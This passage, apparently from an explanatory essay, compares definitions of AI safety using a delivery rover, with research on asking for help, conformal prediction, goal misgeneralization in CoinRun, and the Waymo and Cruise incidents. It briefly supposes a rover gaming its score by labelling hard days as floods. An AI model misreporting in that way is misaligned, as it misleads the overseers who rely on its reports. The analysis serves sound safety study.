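| Numbers describing a state (n) | Share of requests over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
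| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a rover that compared raw images would have to ask for help almost all the time. The constant factors can make this worse, because one of them is the nth power of the greatest distance between any two states.

The rate is slow because the agent has to collect answers from across the state space, and the number of regions to cover multiplies with each new dimension. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that every error is recoverable. Irreversibility alone therefore does not explain the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of requests for help, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a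 computationally intensive calculation over the whole class of policies.

### Asking when plausible explanations disagree

The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and Hutter designed with Neel Nanda asks for help when its plausible hypotheses differ on what the demonstrator would do, rather than when a situation looks unfamiliar.

An experiment tested the imitator in a made-up travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the employee picks each feature with a probability that suits the client. The imitator had to learn these 12 probabilities, with about half a million combinations to consider. A client would leave if the choices became 100 times more probable under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for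 help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients needed a restaurant on only about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of the choices.

The proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is much weaker than this result suggests. If all the combinations have equal prior probability, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the limit scales poorly with the true hypothesis's prior probability, and they don't know whether a better limit exists.

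The two approaches can differ on when to ask for help. If every plausible hypothesis about the operator predicts driving through a flood, the imitator drives through without asking, whereas the distance test would make the rover ask because no similar street is on record. On a familiar street where the hypotheses still predict different actions, the imitator asks, but the distance test may not make the rover ask. Plaut and colleagues chose distances partly because keeping probabilities for every hypothesis is impractical in complex environments. But the distance test, unlike the imitator, needs a measure of similarity, which may be just as hard to supply.

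### Robots that narrow down their options

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may need help because an instruction is ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask for help.

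1. A language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each one a probability.
2. Before deployment, a person labels the correct option in N example cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. The designer chooses a permitted error rate ε and finds the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores run from smallest to largest. Call it q.
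4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15 per cent, q is the 341st score. If q is 0.88, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction mentions plastic and that option gets 0.95, the robot goes ahead.

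If the new case comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. The score is therefore at most q, and the correct option is kept, with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence for the particular set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

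The language model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because a poor model leaves more options open and makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the method asked for help in 86 per cent of kitchen tasks, compared with 67 per cent for Google's PaLM 2.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and the table gives results from 50 trials of each method that asked for help. The "simple threshold" method selects options from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a set total.

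| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Tasks with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple threshold | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed a person's help in almost every task. In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, above the target of 85 per cent, but completed only 76 per cent of tasks. Completion can fall below the target because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. The guarantee also requires the text given to the language model to describe the objects correctly.

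Like the bounds on failure rates, the guarantee holds only for new cases that resemble the examples. Conformal prediction does not detect novelty, so if no example involved a flood and the language model gives "drive on" a probability of 0.97 at a flooded street, only that option remains and the rover drives into the water without asking. Even if some examples involved floods, all the errors that the guarantee permits could occur in those cases.

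### When the system has learned the wrong goal

A system that pursues a proxy goal may be confident in exactly the situations where it needs help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The researchers used 1,000 levels to test each rule for when the agent should ask for help.

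The first rules made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. The agent did better with each of these five rules than with no help. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin in an unusual place. The agent had learned to go right, so moving the coin did not make it unsure which action to take.

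The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what training observations look like and scores how far a new one is from them. This practical counterpart of the distance test did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the rules based on doubt. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early in a level, before the agent had passed the coin.

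Two programs were trained on the test levels to decide when to ask, as a test of whether better timing was possible. Both did far better than any of the other methods. The program that saw the raw image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than to the coin.

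This suggests that the agent's representation does not include the coin at all. The agent didn't need to represent it, because going right was enough to earn the full reward in training. A rule for asking for help that relies on this representation can't respond to what the representation leaves out. The same could happen to a rover whose training never required it to distinguish water from dirt.

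*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, in 19 simulated environments. The agents trained without the expert. To choose between methods without access to the test conditions, the researchers ran a simulation with the trained agent in the expert's place and a less thoroughly trained copy in the agent's. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the methods they tried rather than to the simulation.

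### Whether a system can measure unfamiliarity

The distance test works only if distance reflects the differences that matter for safety. A shallow flood at night may look almost the same to a camera as wet tarmac, in which case the rover would drive into it without asking for help. The rover would also ask for help unnecessarily if new shop signs made a street look very different from anything on record.

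Plaut and colleagues reply that the numbers describing a state can encode anything about the agent's situation, not just its appearance or position. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good encoding would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The agent only needs to be able to tell how far the present state is from the nearest relevant one on record, and it can do this without knowing the encoding or the value of L.

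This weakens the assumption but leaves the difficult part. The distances must come from an encoding for which local generalisation holds, and a system that could calculate them could already tell which differences are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 theorem needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. In CoinRun, the anomaly detector's distances did not pick out the misplaced coin. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its state, so it doesn't cover a rover that can't hear an approaching train.

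### Whether the mentor can help

In the theoretical models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. But if an operator takes five seconds to reply, a rover moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 40 metres in that time. The rover therefore has to detect the problem early or have a safe way to wait, and stopping may not be safe beside a rising river. Plaut and colleagues recommend asking for help in settings where a person is already available, such as a doctor supervising a surgical robot or a backup driver in a car.

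Frequent switching also tires people, even if the total number of requests is low. Cohen and Hutter describe a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues that starts asking for help when the estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. The method makes more requests in total but interrupts people less often.

The mentor's competence matters even more, because regret here measures only how far the agent falls short of the mentor. If the operator would drive into the flood, a rover that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists. Their bounds also limit how quickly an agent with an imperfect mentor becomes unsafe. A mentor who is safe but not especially skilled may be enough, at least when the number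 of states is finite. The 2025 paper cites a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent eventually earns nearly the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one.

A situation that is new to the system may also be new to the mentor, who then has to extrapolate too. The rover's operator may still decide better than the rover, since people know about water from other experience and can ask someone else or leave the rover parked until the street is dry. But the theorems treat the mentor's policy as fixed and take the mentor's action as the standard, so they don't guarantee that the mentor's answer is good.

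## Cases on which the notions disagree

Asking for help works well when a flood blocks an ordinary delivery, because the parcel can wait. Any of the six definitions of safety would accept a rover that stops at the water's edge and calls its operator. They give different answers in these four cases:

- **Medicine.** A patient will die without the medicine the rover is carrying. Every route crosses flooded ground. The rover would reach the patient, but the water would wreck its motor. The operator can answer a call.
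- **Handover.** The rover's planning software finds that two rovers could save an hour a day by swapping parcels halfway. No operator has ever done this.
- **Flash flood.** Water is running down the street and will reach the rover in ten seconds, but the operator needs thirty to reply. The rover can drive through the water, go round by a dry side street or turn back.
- **Blocked street.** The rover meets unfamiliar roadworks in a narrow street and stops, as it does whenever it is unsure. An ambulance behind it cannot pass. There is an empty private drive beside the rover.

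Suppose the engineer's constraints are to keep out of water, keep off private land and hit nobody.

| Definition of safety | Medicine | Handover | Flash flood | Blocked street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the intended goal | Go | Swap, if the operator would approve | Go round | Use the drive |
| Do only what the demonstrator might do | Ask | Do not swap | Ask, but no answer comes | Ask |
| Be acceptable under every plausible objective | No option passes | Do not swap | Go round | Use the drive |
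| Keep to constraints | Stay | Swap | Go round or turn back | Stay |
| Keep the failure rate low | Either, if such cases are rare | Swap, after new tests | Depends on the tests | Either, if such cases are rare |
| Ask for help when unsure | Ask | Ask, then deliver as usual | No answer in time | Stay and ask |

The top row looks best in every column, but only someone who already knows the intended goal can fill it in. A rover that has learned from demonstrations therefore has to rely on one of the other rows.

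### Medicine across a flood

Nearly every operator would sacrifice a rover to save a life, but the demonstrations do not show this. The operator completed every delivery on record, which shows only that a delivery is worth more than the largest penalty incurred on any of those trips. If that penalty was 12 points, a delivery could be worth 20 points or 1,000.

Suppose the route has two dirt cells and two flooded ones and taking it loses 102 points, while staying at the depot scores zero. Going scores −82 if the delivery earns 20 points and 898 if it earns 1,000. Suppose also that an option is acceptable if it scores within 10 points of the best option. Going is unacceptable under the first objective and staying is unacceptable under the second, so neither option is acceptable under both.

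Worst-case rules disagree about whether to stay or go. Staying has the better worst return (0, against −82 for going), but going has the smaller worst shortfall (82, against 898 for staying).

The constraint on water clearly settles the choice, but the patient dies if the rover obeys it. The engineer could add an exception for emergencies, but the rover would then have to judge what counts as an emergency. A limit on the failure rate barely affects the choice, because if such a case comes up once in 100,000 trips, the wrong decision adds only 0.001 percentage points to the rate. Asking the operator is the best of the usable answers here, because the operator knows what the medicine is for.

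In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi detected flood water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Slowing down, a compromise between stopping and carrying on, makes sense in shallow water but does not help if the water is deep enough to carry a car.

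Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped them from driving at times and in places where flooding on faster roads was more likely. This keeps the cars away from the difficult decision without improving how they make it.

### A method nobody has demonstrated

The handover saves time on familiar streets and breaks none of the three rules, but it may still be a mistake. Some customers might need a parcel to stay with one carrier, as with controlled drugs, and no demonstration would show this if operators never swapped anything. A rover that must satisfy every plausible objective cannot swap parcels if even one of those objectives forbids it.

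A rover that imitates its operator would not swap either. It might not even ask, because every plausible hypothesis about the operator predicts an ordinary delivery. This loses an hour a day for as long as the rover is in service.

Testing could support the new method, but the tests would have to include swaps, because 10,000 ordinary deliveries don't test whether two rovers can exchange parcels without dropping them.

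In the models that Plaut, Cohen and their colleagues study, a mentor who is asked for help shows what he or she would do. An operator who has never thought of swapping parcels would simply drive to the customer, so the rover's discovery would go unused. To use it, the rover would have to describe the plan and ask whether it may carry it out. The operator would then be judging a proposal, which is harder than demonstrating a familiar skill, especially if the proposal is complicated.

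### No time for an answer

In the flash flood, a system that relies on asking needs a rule for what to do when nobody replies. The pessimistic imitator, for example, asked 60 per cent of the time when it met a flood, went round it 30 per cent of the time and turned back 10 per cent of the time.

The designers could divide the first two figures by 0.4 so that they add up to 100 per cent. The rover would then go round 75 per cent of the time, turn back 25 per cent, and still never drive through. But this would weaken the guarantee that no action is more probable than under the demonstrator. An action could now be up to 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable, which is the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.4.

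The protection is weakest in the situations least familiar to the rover. There, the imitator might reserve 99.9 per cent of its probability for asking, and the same repair would then allow an action to be 1,000 times as probable as under the demonstrator.

Tests do not help if the operator answered promptly in all of them. The engineer would have to repeat them with slow replies and with no reply. A constraint does better in this case, because a shield with a good model of the water can rule out driving through it without needing a reply. The shield does not choose between the two dry options, but either one keeps the rover intact.

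### When stopping does the harm

Designers often make stopping the default, but in the blocked street stopping causes the harm. Standing still breaks none of the engineer's three rules, while using the drive breaks one. If the rover asks for help, the ambulance has to wait for the reply.

The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* describes a Waymo robotaxi that similarly blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The car had stopped across a street, and it stayed there until a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and had it moved. The delay lasted only a few minutes. In July 2026 the US regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

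When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by the standards body SAE, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre that gets the car there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

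In January 2020, the entry by the British standards body BSI, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), still described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June it described a stopped condition intended to reduce the risk, which is less than the name suggests. Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers studied a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They concluded that braking this way could be unsafe because of the traffic behind.

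Using a fallback state therefore also requires extrapolation. Its designers decided where a car should stop in the breakdowns they anticipated. In a new situation, the car has to judge whether a place is of the right kind and whether it can get there without hurting anyone, and it can be wrong about both.

Leaving a fallback state is no easier. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop in this way, including flooding. Under European rules, a fully automated car may leave the state only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. But if a river is rising, waiting makes things worse. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions in the rules for removing a car when the cause persists.

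The United Nations has circulated a draft regulation on automated driving that will count as adopted unless countries oppose it within six months (United Nations, 2026). The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition". Its requirements set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how or what the end state should be, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the text, adds that manufacturers would not have to report a car that stops in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define such a place.

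### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at about 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h), and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact.

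Two errors led to this manoeuvre. First, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, because the pedestrian was low on the ground and largely hidden from the car's laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side collision. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected its position as a place to stop.

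The car stopped when it did because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement and the wheels turned unevenly, which triggered a fault response. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), as Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The fallback plan may have been reasonable for the collision the software inferred. Its designers wanted to move cars out of traffic, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged this. No fixed choice between stopping and pulling over would have been right both in Austin, where an ambulance needed a car to move, and in San Francisco, where the pedestrian needed one to stay where it was.

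Remote staff connected to Cruise's car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over, so a short wait would have helped. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, despite public pressure to clear the road. Caution across plausible explanations also supports waiting, because a few seconds' wait after a side impact delays some traffic, while moving is unacceptable if a person may be under the car. But this requires software that still treats a person under the car as possible, and Cruise's software had classified the collision as a side impact.

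Precedent would also have counted against moving. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. However, an imitator that classified the impact as a minor side collision might still have predicted that a driver would pull over.

### Whether one kind of safety implies another

These cases show that a system can meet one definition and fail another. Three counterexamples make the gaps precise.

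A system can obey its constraints without pursuing the intended goal. A delivery rover, for example, could stay out of water, off private land and away from pedestrians, yet take every parcel to the house next door to the right one. A system can also pursue the intended goal while breaking a constraint, as a rover does if it drives through a flood to deliver medicine.

Following precedent does not imply a low failure rate in new conditions. Suppose an operator has driven only on dry roads, always brakes five metres before a junction, and would do the same on ice. A rover that copies this operator perfectly never fails in summer. If a third of junctions are icy in January and the rover slides through all the icy ones, it fails at a third of junctions even though it does exactly what the operator would have done.

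A low average failure rate does not exclude a catastrophe. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years.

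A good safety record would not have ruled out this crash, which was Cruise's first with a pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A fleet that averages one such collision per 10 million miles has about a 61 per cent chance of driving five million miles without one, and at one per 100 million miles the chance is about 95 per cent.

Some implications hold if we add an assumption about situations that nobody has observed. If the demonstrator would not enter water in any situation, a policy at a finite KL divergence from the demonstrator never enters it either. If the intended objective is among the plausible ones, a policy that is acceptable under all of them is acceptable under the intended one.

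### Systems that do nothing

A rover that never leaves its depot can pass most of these tests, although it does nothing useful. Each definition therefore needs a usefulness condition, which requires the system to achieve something.

| Definition of safety | Why a parked rover can pass | A condition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | It pursues no wrong goal competently | Low regret against the best policy |
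| Precedent | The operator sometimes takes a day off | A limit on divergence over a whole month |
| Every plausible objective | It does as well as having no rover, if that is the minimum | A higher minimum on familiar maps |
| Constraints | It never enters water or hits anyone | A minimum number of deliveries |
| Failure rate | It has no accidents | Counting missed deliveries as failures |
| Asking for help | It never meets anything unfamiliar | Low regret against the mentor |

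The condition for precedent depends on the period it covers. Suppose the operator takes one day in 20 off, at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 can make any action up to 20 times as likely, so if it chooses each day separately and parking scores best, it can park the rover every day. The KL divergence of one day off is log 20, or about 3 nats, but 30 days off in a row add up to about 90 nats. A limit of 10 nats for the month would rule out parking every day but still allow an occasional day off.

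Requests for help must also be limited, as Plaut and colleagues limit them, because a rover that asks at every step saves nobody any work.

A usefulness condition can also be too strong. If the rover must complete every delivery, it has to drive through the flood even to deliver socks. The engineer could instead require it to deliver 95 per cent of parcels on dry days and leave floods out of the target. The rover would then have to recognise floods, and if its score depended on its own reports, it would benefit from classifying difficult days as floods.

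### When no action passes every test

Since each definition misses something, a designer might require a system to pass several tests at once. Let Aᵢ(s) be the set of actions that pass test i in situation s. With three tests, the permitted actions are those in all three sets:

A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ A₃(s).

An extra test can remove actions from this set but can't add any, so the set may end up empty. Suppose there is one dry route to the patient after all, along a railway embankment the rover isn't permitted to use.

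| Option | Keeps out of water | Has permission | Medicine arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the flood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use the embankment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stay at the depot | Yes | Yes | No |

For each pair of tests, one option passes both, but no option passes all three. An engineer who checked the tests only two at a time would therefore miss the conflict.

A shield that looks several moves ahead can sometimes avoid such dead ends, for example by keeping the rover out of a narrow street where it might get stuck. The shield does not help in the medicine case, because the rover did not cause the flood or the patient's illness.

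Ranking the tests in advance is as crude here as it is for conflicting constraints. If permission ranks last, the rover takes the embankment to deliver the medicine, but also to deliver the socks. To treat the two parcels differently, the designers would need to assign a penalty to each violation, which reintroduces a reward function.

Where a test has a threshold, loosening it is simpler. If every option carries more than a 5 per cent risk of an accident, the system could choose the one with the lowest risk. But if the system drops the limit whenever no option meets it, the limit provides no protection in the worst situations, where every available risk may be high.

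Asking has an advantage over the other methods if the operator can be reached, because the operator can add an option. For example, the operator might call the railway company and get permission for the rover to use the embankment. If the operator does not answer, the rover stays parked at the depot and the medicine does not arrive, unless the designers have chosen another default.
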